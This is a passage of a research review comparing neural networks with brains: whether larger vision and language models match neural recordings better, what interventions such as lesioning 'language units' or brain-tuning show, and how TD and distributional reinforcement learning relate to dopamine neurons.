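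Nastase and colleagues could reply that the aliens would still need a format flexible enough for human language, and that a population code is the obvious candidate. That would be consistent with Resnik's point, because the aliens could share the format without sharing the mechanism. The two sides disagree more about whether to call language models "models" of the brain. Nastase and colleagues think language models can serve as "animal models" for studying language. Resnik points out that medical researchers choose an animal because they already have evidence about its mechanisms. They use ferrets to study influenza because ferrets' lungs resemble ours in the relevant ways, and mice to study tumours because mice and people share cancer-related genetic pathways.

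Resnik thinks language models are better described as tools. A researcher with a theory of why some sentences are hard to read may need to know how predictable each word is, and a language model can estimate this reasonably well. The researcher can then use the theory to make predictions about readers without assuming that the model arrives at its probabilities the way a person would.

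## Do more capable networks resemble brains more?

The contravariance principle implies that networks should resemble brains more closely as they become more capable. Whether they do matters for AI alignment, which is mainly concerned with the most capable systems, whereas most comparisons with brains have used small or old ones. If similarity keeps rising with capability, results from GPT-2 probably understate how closely newer models resemble brains. If it levels off or falls, those results may be a poor guide to newer models.

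### Vision networks that match human accuracy

Yamins and colleagues reported in 2014 that networks trained to recognise objects responded to images much as neurons in monkeys' IT cortex do. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) recounts that such a network predicted the neurons' responses better than one trained directly on the recordings. For some years, more accurate networks also predicted neural responses better, so neuroscientists could hope that engineers would produce better models of the brain as a by-product.

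Linsley and colleagues found that this relationship no longer holds. They compared networks' IT scores on Brain-Score with their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the objects in photographs. The best scores rose with accuracy up to about 70%, where networks explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and then fell. A second set of recordings, from monkeys looking at different parts of natural images, gave a similar result for several hundred networks from a public library. Of these networks, 111 (30%) were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

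The team's explanation is that the most accurate networks rely on features that people don't use. In an online game, people marked the parts of each picture they considered important for recognising the object. The team compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The match was best for a network that captured about half of the variation in people's marks. It was much worse for more accurate networks, which made more use of features like background textures and even labels. When the team trained networks to rely on the parts people had marked, the networks also predicted IT better.

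Other studies of vision have not found a decline. Matsuyama, Sasaki and Nishimoto (2023), in *Applicability of scaling laws to vision encoding models*, predicted human fMRI recordings from networks with 86 million to 4.3 billion parameters, and the larger networks did better. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, tested more than 600 networks on eight datasets, which included recordings from neurons in macaques and fMRI and MEG recordings from people. They fitted curves of the form

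$$S = E - A\,(X + 10^{\lambda})^{-\alpha}$$

where $S$ is the score after correcting for noise, and $X$ is the number of training images, the number of parameters or the amount of computation. The other letters are constants, and $E$ is the level at which the score stops rising. Scores levelled off on all eight datasets, and they did so sooner with more parameters than with more training images.

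A rising curve of this form can flatten but never turn down, so the fitted curves alone could not have shown a decline. But Gokce and colleagues also compared scores directly with accuracy and found that more accurate networks still scored higher on average, although the differences among the best were small. This average covers many brain areas, whereas Linsley's falling trend is based on only the highest-scoring networks at each level of accuracy, in a single area, IT. The average could therefore flatten even while the best IT scores fall. Neither study suggests that further gains in accuracy will bring networks much closer to the brain.

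Gokce's team also found that networks with different designs scored very differently after a little training but similarly after a lot. They take this as a sign that the networks are converging on a common way of representing images. If so, the networks are becoming more like one another without becoming much more like the brain, which is a problem for the convergence argument because it predicts both.

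However, the plateau may partly reflect a shortage of brain recordings, since scores also depend on how many recordings the regression learns from. On four datasets, the team's curve for the number of recordings would eventually reach a perfect score. In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in networks trained directly on recordings from more than 2.3 million mouse neurons. More recordings kept improving the predictions, but making the networks larger eventually stopped helping.

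### Larger language models, higher brain scores

In the best-known studies of model size, larger language models predicted brain activity better. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) tested six OPT models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on fMRI recordings from three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts. Predictions improved by about 15% from the smallest model to the one with 30 billion parameters, then stopped improving.

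The team suspects the regression causes the plateau. Because the blood response is slow, they gave the regression the model's activations from two, four, six and eight seconds earlier, which quadrupled the number of inputs. They had about 33,000 data points for each voxel.

| Model | Units per layer | Inputs to the regression |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 5,120 | 20,480 |
| OPT-30B | 7,168 | 28,672 |
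| OPT-66B | 9,216 | 36,864 |
| OPT-175B | 12,288 | 49,152 |

For models with more than 30 billion parameters, the regression had more weights than data points, so it could have become less accurate even if the larger models were more like the brain. Model size mattered much less than the amount of data. A model ten times as large improved predictions by about 4.4%, while fitting the smallest model's regression to ten times as many stories improved them by 122%.

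Hong and colleagues, in *Scale matters*, found a similar pattern in ECoG recordings of people listening to a half-hour story. Scores rose with size from 82 million parameters and levelled off at around 7 billion. The largest OPT model they tested, with 66 billion, did significantly worse than some smaller ones. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025) used the models' attention instead of the vectors for individual words, and also found that larger models matched the brain better.

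*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies and concluded that the evidence supports a link between capability and similarity to brains. But only five of the studies dealt mainly with scale. Three, including Gao's and Antonello's, found that larger models matched brain activity better, while a fourth reached the opposite conclusion. The fifth found that 100 million words of training were enough to bring a model close to its maximum score.

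### More inputs or a better model?

In that fifth study, *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) argue that larger models score higher mostly because their vectors have more dimensions. Even a network with random parameters mixes recent words in thousands of ways, and a regression can pick out whichever mixtures happen to correlate with the recordings. A larger network gives the regression more mixtures to choose from.

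To test this, Lin and colleagues compared models from the Pythia family with untrained copies of the same size, using activations from four depths in each model, three sets of reading times and two sets of fMRI recordings. The untrained copies also generally matched the data better as they got larger. Trained models scored higher overall, but their advantage over the untrained copies shrank significantly with size in 14 of the 20 comparisons. On three of the five datasets, including both fMRI ones, it fell to zero at a few billion parameters. If so, the training that makes a large model capable would add nothing to its match with the brain.

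There are several reasons to doubt such a strong conclusion. An untrained network still gives different words different activations, so subtracting its score can remove real responses to language along with the effect of having more inputs. For the Pereira recordings, Lin's team also divided the sentences as Schrimpf's team had in 2021, a method that especially inflates the scores of untrained networks. Finally, they averaged activity across language regions, so they could not detect information that appears only in the pattern across voxels.

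Hong's team addressed this more directly by reducing every model's vectors to the same length. Scores still rose with size, so the number of inputs can't be the whole explanation. But a reviewer pointed out that this control seemed to lower the scores of larger models more. Hong and colleagues reply that shortening the vectors may have discarded small but useful features. They also compared trained and untrained versions of only one model, a small one, so they haven't ruled out Lin's explanation for the larger ones.

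*fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier, 2024) reports a result that is harder to attribute to longer vectors. Across 28 models, predictions of left-hemisphere activity improved more with model size than predictions of right-hemisphere activity. Language depends more on the left hemisphere in most people. The regression has the same number of inputs for both hemispheres, so extra inputs alone should help both. They might still help the left more if its recordings contain more signal that a model can predict.

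AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, controlled for length in another way. They chose 128 units from each model that responded more strongly to sentences than to stimuli such as lists of nonwords. Neuroscientists use the same comparison to locate the brain's language areas. With 128 units per model, the average score across five datasets fell as Pythia models grew from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. Fixing the number of units could disadvantage large models, since it leaves out more of what they represent, but selecting more units hardly changed the models' ranking.

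So the rise with size is partly an effect of longer vectors, but the studies differ on how much of the rise remains after accounting for vector length. Repeating Antonello's analysis with untrained copies of the same models and with entire stories held out would help settle this. The 20 hours of recordings per person would also make the regression less likely to have too little data.

### What models learn after their scores level off

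AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested eight Pythia models at 34 points during training, over about 300 billion tokens. Brain scores peaked after about 8 billion tokens, less than 3% of the way through. Performance on grammar tests levelled off around the same time, while performance on tests of world knowledge and reasoning kept improving. Early in training, models that predicted the next word better also had higher brain scores, but this relationship faded after about 2 billion tokens.

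The team concludes that language models "outgrow" the brain's language network. People with damage limited to that network can lose much of their language and still reason or do arithmetic, so other parts of the brain must support those abilities. On this view, a model's score for the language network stops rising because the model has moved on to learning abilities that the brain's language network doesn't support. This plateau would not show that large models reason differently from people, since the score doesn't cover the parts of the brain that support reasoning.

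But grammar and brain scores could rise together early in training without one causing the other. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) came closer to an experiment in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* by compressing models, either storing their parameters less precisely or setting some of them to zero. Compression made it harder to recover grammar and the links between sentences from the models' activations, but most methods left the brain scores largely unchanged. If knowledge of grammar produced the scores, we would expect them to fall too.

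Oota's team also compared models of different sizes, using recordings of nine people and models from the newer Qwen2.5, LLaMA and DeepSeek-R1 families. Models with 3 billion parameters scored as well as those with 7 to 14 billion, and much better than those with 1 to 1.5 billion. This was true across the whole brain, not just in language areas. But listening to a story may not require the kind of reasoning larger models excel at. The team also gave the models at most 20 words of context, so the larger ones could not use anything earlier in the story.

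Scores leveled off at 3 billion parameters in this study and at 30 billion in Antonello's, which had about nine times as much data for fitting the regression. We would expect this difference if the plateau depends partly on the amount of data, although the two studies differ in other ways.

Size may have a different effect on the order of processing. Raugel, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, report that larger models with more context process language in an order closer to the brain's. This would be more relevant to mechanism than a higher brain score. However, Hong's results don't fully fit this finding. In a small model, the layers that best predicted each brain area roughly followed the hierarchy of language areas, but in larger models the best layers came relatively early and later layers matched the brain less well.

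### The gap between the tested models and the strongest ones

The largest language model in these studies is OPT-175B, which Meta released in 2022 after training it on 180 billion tokens. It was roughly as capable as GPT-3, from 2020, and could write fluent text but was unreliable on problems with several steps. The strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

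Parameter count is an imperfect guide to this gap, because newer models do more with fewer parameters. Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters outperforms OPT-175B on most tests, so Oota's study may include more capable models than Antonello's. Its models are still far less capable than the strongest ones. Oota's team also deliberately used models without post-training for specific tasks, whereas the strongest models have had a great deal of post-training. The evidence on whether post-training raises brain scores is mixed. López-Cardona and colleagues cite one study in which training models to follow instructions raised scores by 6% on average, but Gao's team found no significant benefit after controlling for size.

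The gap is smaller in vision, where Gokce and colleagues included recent networks such as DINOv3. For language, researchers can't read the activations of the strongest models because their developers keep the parameters private. But they could test much more capable models than they have so far, since anyone can download gpt-oss-120b and other large models.

Extending any of these trends to the strongest language models would be a guess. Those models probably still represent some of the same information about word meanings as the brain, because they need it to predict text and the scores of large models mostly level off rather than collapse. There is much less reason to assume that they resemble the brain in planning or long chains of reasoning. The models in these studies were much weaker at both than the strongest models are, and the people in the scanners were mostly listening to stories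 or reading. To find out whether the strongest models reason as people do, researchers would have to compare the two while both solve difficult problems.

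## What happens when researchers intervene?

Brain scores come from ordinary reading and listening, in which many features of language vary together. Researchers can separate some of these features by intervening. Interventions also come closest to testing predictive validity, because researchers can check whether a change they make or choose in one system has the predicted effect in the other.

Ideally, researchers would disable part of a network and the corresponding part of a brain, then check whether both lose the same ability. Since they can't disable parts of healthy people's brains, they have used networks to choose what animals see or people read, or changed the networks themselves.

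### Using a network to control a brain

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a network to control neurons in visual area V4 of macaques. They recorded the neurons' responses to images and fitted a regression to predict those responses from the network's activations. Then they adjusted the pixels of a new image step by step to raise the predicted response of a chosen neuron.

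The monkeys' neurons responded more strongly to the finished images than to natural images, by about 40% on average according to MIT News. Exciting one neuron while keeping its neighbours quiet was harder. The team managed this for most of the neurons it tried, but called the method "not yet perfect".

This is better evidence than a brain score because the images were unlike those used to fit the regression. Dujmović's network, which relied on patches, also matched monkey recordings. But images designed with it would probably have contained patches, which should have had little effect on the monkeys' neurons.

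In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) used GPT2-XL to choose sentences meant to raise or lower the language network's response. Five people first read 1,000 varied sentences in an fMRI scanner, and the team fitted a regression to predict the network's average response from GPT2-XL's activations. Its predictions for held-out sentences correlated with the actual responses at 0.38. The team then searched about 1.8 million other sentences for those with the highest and lowest predicted responses, and tested them on new people.

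The sentences chosen to excite the language network produced responses about 86% higher than ordinary sentences did, and those chosen to suppress it produced responses about 98% lower. One of the exciting sentences was "Buy sell signals remains a particular", and one of the suppressing ones was "We were sitting on the couch".

These effects are large, but they don't require a shared mechanism. Tuckute and colleagues found that the response depended largely on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was. Any system that tracks those two properties might choose similar sentences, even if it processes them differently from the brain. The experiment also measured only the overall strength of the response, not how the brain processed the sentence.

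Like the forced swim test, a neural network can be a useful screen without sharing the target's mechanism. James DiCarlo, who worked on the monkey study, similarly told MIT News, "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful." To test whether GPT-2 shares the brain's mechanism, researchers would need sentences for which it and a simpler model, such as a regression on surprisal and grammaticality, make opposite predictions.

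### Removing word length

Researchers can also remove information from a network's activations and test whether the activations still predict brain activity. *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* (Oota, Çelik and colleagues, 2023), the study behind Toneva's example of word length, compared three models trained on text with two trained on speech. It used fMRI recordings of six people who had both read and listened to the same stories.

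To remove a feature such as the number of letters, they fitted a ridge regression that predicts the activations from that feature, then subtracted the prediction:

$$R = W - L\hat{\theta}$$

Here $W$ is the activations, $L$ is the feature to be removed, $\hat{\theta}$ is the fitted weights, and $R$ is what remains of the activations after the removal. The team removed simple features of the text, the sound and the moving display of words, then used $R$ in place of $W$ to predict the recordings.

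| Models | Match with early sensory areas after removal | Match with language areas after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on text | almost none in auditory cortex during listening; a little in visual cortex during reading | most of it remained |
| Trained on speech | considerable in auditory cortex | none above chance |

The number of letters mattered most for the text models. Removing information about it from BERT reduced the match with early visual areas during reading by 80–100%, but reduced the match with language areas by only 0–20%. So the text models' match with language areas, unlike their match with auditory cortex, was not just a by-product of word length.

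The speech models seemed to share something about sound with the auditory cortex, but their match with language areas depended entirely on simple features. A brain score for those areas would have misleadingly suggested that the models represented meaning.

The remaining match in language areas could still have a fairly simple source, because the team didn't remove word position or static word embeddings. The method also changes only the activations that go into the regression, while the language model itself runs as usual. It can therefore show what a brain score depends on, but not what the model needs to process language.

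### Disabling "language units"

Researchers can disable parts of a model to find out which ones it needs. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) identified "language units" by ranking units on how much more strongly they responded to 240 sentences than to 240 strings of nonwords. The top 1% is about 1,300 of the 131,072 units in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Disabling the language units (the top 1%) disrupted the models' language much more than disabling random units. Most models normally continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", and still did so without a random 1% of their units. Without its language units, one model repeated the word "fool". Across ten models, disabling only the top 0.125% of units had a large effect on language test scores (a standardised effect size of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units). The language units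 also responded more to sentences than to arithmetic or computer code, and small sets of them predicted brain recordings better than random sets did.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, object that the damage may have little to do with language. They suspect that the search for language units simply found a few outlier units in these models, whose activations are up to 20 times as large as those of other units in their layer. Even recording these activations imprecisely can ruin a model's performance, and setting them to zero forces the model into a state it never normally enters.

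This objection is only partly convincing. AlKhamissi's team ranked units by a t-value, which divides the difference in a unit's activation between sentences and nonwords by how much its activations vary. Multiplying a unit's activations by 20 wouldn't change its t-value, so size alone can't put a unit on the list. But the list would include an outlier that also distinguishes sentences from nonwords, while a random 1% of units would usually contain few outliers. A fairer comparison would use random units with equally large activations and replace activations with their average values instead of zero.

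Other attempts to locate abilities this way have had mixed results. AlKhamissi's team found units specialised for reasoning in only three models and for understanding other people's beliefs in only four. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) compared disabling the selected units with disabling random units and the least active ones. Disabling the least active units sometimes did more damage than disabling the selected ones. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), disabling neurons selective for Chinese hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models tested, while disabling neurons selective for English had no clear selective effect in 12 of them. Using a different measure of a neuron's importance reversed this asymmetry.

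Damage to the human language network can leave reasoning intact, which makes the network distinctive, but the experiment also didn't reproduce this result in language models. As AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge, a model without its language units can't do any task given in words. This isn't a fair test of whether reasoning is separate from language in the model, though, because a patient can work from pictures or written numbers, while these models receive only text.

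Hanna and colleagues used another method to look for that separation. For each of ten tasks, they found a *circuit*, a small set of connections that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance when they replace the activity of all other connections with activity from a different input. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The other five tested uses of language, such as keeping track of which object is in which box.

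In the human brain, one network supports all aspects of linguistic form, so circuits for the five formal tasks should overlap heavily. But the median overlap between circuits for two formal tasks was only 0.15 (1 would mean identical circuits), compared with 0.11 for a formal and a functional task. However, circuits for formal tasks performed other formal tasks better than functional ones. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found more sharing within a narrower range of grammar. Disabling the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical phenomenon reduced accuracy on it by 7.6%, compared with 1.7% for random units.

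Researchers have also tried to reproduce particular language disorders. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for lesions that made 11 models retell Cinderella or describe making a sandwich as people with aphasia do. It produced the broken grammar of Broca's aphasia in 15 of 22 settings and the incoherent speech of Wernicke's aphasia in 17. However, a classifier guided the search towards output that resembled aphasia, so the resemblance shows face validity at best. Reproducing a symptom that the search had not selected for would be more informative.

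### Training a model to predict brains badly

Disabling parts of a model can lower its brain score too, but this is hard to interpret if the model stops working. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) disabled a core of parameters that several languages share, and the models became worse at predicting activity in language areas. They also became much worse at language in general, so we would expect their predictions to suffer. Smaller lesions aimed at one language left the models working and had more selective effects, although English and French lesions each affected the predictions for speakers of both languages.

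Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tried to remove the match between language models and the brain while keeping the models' ability to predict words. They used BERT, GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with fMRI recordings of people reading a *Harry Potter* chapter or stories from a radio programme. During training, a linear predictor learned to predict the recordings from each model's activations, while the model learned to make that predictor fail and continued its ordinary language training on the same text.

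Such training could harm a model for reasons unrelated to the brain, so Merlin and Toneva put a comparison model through the same procedure with the brain images in the wrong order. They compared the two models only if both predicted words equally well and the one trained with correctly ordered images was significantly worse at predicting brain activity. For BERT and the *Harry Potter* data, the models for six of the eight participants met these conditions.

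They then ran more than 200 tests of whether a classifier could recover a linguistic property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activations. Overall, the comparison models scored higher significantly more often. The difference was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent with the radio stories, where the training had removed less of the match. Averaged across all models and datasets, no single area of language, such as syntax or meaning, showed a significant difference.

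Merlin and Toneva conclude that similarity to the brain is important for linguistic competence. Their experiment is better evidence that brain recordings and linguistic tests depend on some of the same information. Making the predictor fail required obscuring whatever information the model's activations shared with the recordings, which would include word meanings and probably sentence length. The benchmark then tested how well classifiers could recover much of the same information, including sentence length.

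The shuffled control can't exclude this explanation. A predictor can learn little from brain images in the wrong order, so the comparison model had little to remove and probably lost less information of any kind. A stricter control would remove an equal amount of linguistic information that doesn't help predict brain activity. If that did less damage, brain-relevant information would have some special importance. The two models also predicted words equally well, so the loss affected what classifiers could recover from the activations but not performance on the basic task.

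### Training a model to resemble a brain

Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, went in the opposite direction and trained three sizes of Pythia to resemble brain recordings more closely. The recordings were responses to the 627 sentences in the Pereira data, and Rahbar reduced them to 128 components. During ordinary language training, a second objective rewarded a higher CKA score between a layer's activations and these components.

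Rahbar included two controls, one with the brain responses shuffled across sentences and one with random noise of the same dimensions. Neither target corresponded to the brain's response to a given sentence. The table shows the results for the smallest model, averaged over 20 training runs. The grammar test, BLiMP, checks whether a model gives a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

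| Training target | Similarity to the real recordings (CKA) | Accuracy on the grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| None (language training only) | 0.10 | 74.1% |
| Real recordings | 0.34 | 74.5% |
| Shuffled recordings | 0.31 | 74.2% |
| Noise | 0.31 | 73.6% |

Almost all of the increase in similarity also occurred with targets that contained no usable information about the brain. The part that depended on the real recordings was small but statistically reliable at all three model sizes: 0.028 here, and 0.068 and 0.064 in the larger models. A researcher who reported only the first two rows would leave out this comparison and could say that similarity had more than tripled, to over 60% of the reliability ceiling of 0.54.

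Part of the explanation is that CKA can be well above zero for unrelated data. Each of the 128 components is a pattern of high and low values across the 627 sentences. There are about 627 independent patterns of this kind, so the target takes up about a fifth of them. Shuffling the sentences produces another 128 patterns, and on average about a fifth of each one will lie within the original set by chance. If there are $k$ components with equal variance and $n$ sentences, then

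$$\text{CKA}(\text{real}, \text{shuffled}) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(PQ)}{k} \approx \frac{k^2/n}{k} = \frac{k}{n}$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the projections onto the two sets of patterns, and $\operatorname{tr}(PQ)$ measures their overlap. For Rahbar's target, $k/n$ is $128/627$, or 0.204, and the measured value was also 0.204. Keeping 256 components would have doubled it to 0.41. Researchers often choose the number of components to preserve most of the variation in the recordings, without considering that this also raises the baseline.

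We can't simply subtract 0.204 from a model's score, though, because that baseline is for comparing two targets, and a model's activations have a different structure. The model without brain training scored only 0.10, below the baseline. Rahbar found that training towards any target of this kind raised the score to about 0.31. This is probably because the model saw only 16 sentences at a time, and with 128 components nearly all of those sentences look about equally different from one another. Each target would then mainly train the model to spread its sentences apart, which can raise CKA whether or not the target comes from a brain.

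Training on the real recordings didn't significantly improve grammar at any model size. For the smallest model, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.4. Making the brain objective ten times as strong raised similarity to 0.38, but grammar still didn't improve.

This null result has limits. Rahbar measured similarity on the same sentences used for training, so we don't know whether even the small brain-specific gain would carry over to new ones. The recordings may also contain little that could help with grammar. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, altered the same 627 sentences by scrambling word order, removing words or replacing whole sentences, and found that the match between models and brains came mainly from word meanings.

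### Do the two studies conflict?

The main results are compatible. Merlin and Toneva removed information that a model already had, while Rahbar tried to add more, and a model could depend on some of the information it shares with brains without benefiting from more of it. The studies also measured different outcomes. Merlin and Toneva tested what classifiers could recover from the activations, while Rahbar tested which sentences the model assigned higher probability.

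The findings on brain-tuning conflict more directly. Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict brain recordings better, and these brain-tuned models beat the comparison models in every setting. But the comparison models had gone through adversarial training, which may have harmed them. The original pre-trained models are a tougher comparison, and the brain-tuned models did significantly better than those in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. The two exceptions both used *Harry Potter*.

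Even those four gains might not come from the brain recordings, because the brain-tuned models had also received extra language training on the stories. The study lacked a control model tuned in the same way, without the adversarial step, to predict shuffled recordings. Rahbar ran that kind of control and found almost no difference. The two studies disagree about whether brain-tuning helps, but only Rahbar's design can separate the effect of the brain data from that of the training.

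Brain-tuning may be more useful for models that lack something the recordings contain. Speech models are the obvious candidates, because their match with language areas disappeared once Oota's team removed simple features. Merlin and Toneva cite a 2025 study in which brain-tuning significantly improved a speech model's performance on tasks involving meaning. Toneva adds that brain-tuned models can predict the brain activity of new people hearing new stories, and that their layers follow the brain's order of processing more closely. These results are more promising than a higher score on the training data, but a model can gain information about meaning from brain recordings without processing it as a brain does. Gaining that information also need not make the model safer, as some researchers hope brain-tuning will.

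## Which past transfers between brains and networks have held up?

Most claims about language models and brains are only a few years old, so researchers have had little time to find out which fail. Three exchanges between neuroscience and AI have a longer record. They concern how animals learn from rewards, keep track of their position, and recognise objects in distorted images.

### Reward learning

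An animal that finds food has to work out which earlier events predicted it. In the early 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced an algorithm for this kind of problem, *temporal-difference (TD) learning*. It compares each prediction with the next one instead of waiting for the final outcome. The difference is the TD error:

$$\delta(t) = r(t) + \gamma V(t+1) - V(t)$$

Here $r(t)$ is the reward at time $t$, $V(t)$ is the total future reward the system predicts at that time, and $V(t+1)$ is its prediction a moment later. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. A positive error means things are going better than predicted, so the algorithm raises its earlier prediction.

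Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable time, and juice worth 1 follows a second later. Let $\gamma$ be 1, and let the algorithm correct half of its error after each trial.

| Trial | Reward expected once the light is on | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 1 | 0 |
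| After many trials, but with no juice | 1 | 1 | −1 |

When a temporal-difference learning model learns that a light predicts juice, its prediction error moves from the juice to the light, and becomes negative if the juice doesn't arrive. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) pointed out that the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys follows the same pattern. Before training, most of these neurons fired a burst when the monkey received juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate exactly when the juice was due.

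The recordings of dopamine neurons came before the comparison with the algorithm, so at first this was a match with known data, though a demanding one because the algorithm specifies when the signal should rise, fall or stay the same. Schultz and colleagues also made new predictions. For example, if two lights precede the juice, the neurons should respond only to the first, and leaving out the second should cause a dip. Sutton and Barto had based the algorithm partly on how animals behave when they learn, but had not designed it to match dopamine neurons.

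The theory left open how brains represent the time since the light came on, which a system has to do to predict when the juice will arrive. Schultz and colleagues used a simple scheme with a separate signal for each moment after the light, and conceded that almost nothing was known about how brains do this.

### From AI back to dopamine neurons

The standard algorithm learns only the average reward. AI researchers later developed *distributional reinforcement learning*, which learns how likely each possible reward is. In one version, many predictors learn side by side, and each gives a different weight to good and bad surprises:

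$$V_i \leftarrow V_i + \begin{cases} \alpha_i^{+}\,\delta_i & \text{if } \delta_i > 0 \\ \alpha_i^{-}\,\delta_i & \text{if } \delta_i \leq 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the reward is either 0 or 10, with equal probability. A predictor that gives rewards above its prediction three times the weight of rewards below it settles at 7.5, because $3 \times (10 - 7.5) = 7.5 - 0$. A predictor that weights both equally settles at 5. If a reward of 6 then arrives, it is below the first prediction but above the second.

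| Predictor | Weight on good and bad surprises | Learned prediction | Error if 6 arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 1 to 3 | 2.5 | +3.5 |
| Balanced | 1 to 1 | 5 | +1 |
| Optimistic | 3 to 1 | 7.5 | −1.5 |

If brains use distributional reinforcement learning, the same reward should excite some dopamine neurons and suppress others. Under the standard theory, all of them should switch from suppression to excitement at about the same reward size. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues tested this in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), using recordings from mice that received random amounts of water, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. At 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly more than usual and 10 fired significantly less. Each neuron's switching point was fairly consistent between two random halves of the data (r = 0.58), so noise can't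 explain the differences.

Neurons that responded more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones also had higher switching points, as the optimistic predictor does. This confirmed a further prediction that was less likely to hold by chance. The approximate distribution of rewards could even be reconstructed from the neurons' responses.

The team tested its new prediction on recordings that another laboratory had made for earlier studies. Nobody could therefore have designed the experiment to favour the theory, although the team could still choose how to analyse the data. The sample was also small, with 40 neurons from six mice. A later study, *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, found the same relationship between optimism and the weighting of surprises in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates. This is better evidence because it comes from another brain area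 and other animals.

Other work raises questions about the cause and purpose of this variety. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* shows how the uneven weights could arise if neurons adjust their responses to the range of rewards. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* grouped neurons by where they appeared to send their signals. In its model, some groups would estimate rewards accurately, while others would consistently underestimate them. Some of the variety might therefore reflect different jobs rather than a shared code for the whole distribution.

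Two of the researchers, Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020), also argued in the opposite direction, writing in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* that the finding "validates distributional reinforcement learning" as a method for AI, since the brain already uses it. The finding adds little support for the method, because it had already improved scores on a standard set of 57 Atari games.

### A rival account of dopamine

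*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposed that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, rather than signaling a prediction error. In its model, ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), an animal that receives a reward looks back to check whether a cue came before it more often than chance would explain. ANCCR also reproduces many of the classic results that had supported TD learning, so those results can't distinguish between the two.

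The team therefore designed eleven tests for which the theories make different predictions. In one, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar solution at random, about every 12 seconds. The TD account predicts that the dopamine response starts high and falls slightly as the mice learn to expect sugar in that place, but it rose in every mouse. The response was also larger after a longer wait, whereas TD predicts a larger response to an early reward because it is more surprising. When the team permanently lengthened the delay between a sound and the sugar from 3 to 9 seconds, the response to the sound did not drop significantly, although TD predicts a drop because a more distant reward counts for less.

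Defenders of TD learning replied with their own experiment. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), Qian, Burrell and colleagues gave mice extra rewards between the usual pairings of a cue and a reward. The dopamine response to the original cue weakened when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when a second cue preceded them. They report that this result conflicts with ANCCR but fits TD learning if the model represents the time between trials suitably. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* objects that the mice may have treated the two cues as equivalent, in which case ANCCR could also explain the result.

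The condition about the time between trials matters because the 1997 theory put few constraints on how time is represented. If researchers can choose that representation after seeing the data, TD learning becomes hard to refute. Qian's team partly answers this worry by showing that networks trained with TD learning develop a similar representation without anyone specifying it.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) presents another challenge to standard TD models. Mice given a sound followed by sugar about once a minute took an average of 94 trials to learn the connection, while mice given ten minutes between trials needed only 8.8. Both groups took about the same total time, so nine out of ten trials in the first group apparently contributed nothing. Standard TD models could match this result by using a learning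 rate ten times as high for the second group, but the theory doesn't explain why the rate should change in exactly that proportion, whereas ANCCR's account of learning does.

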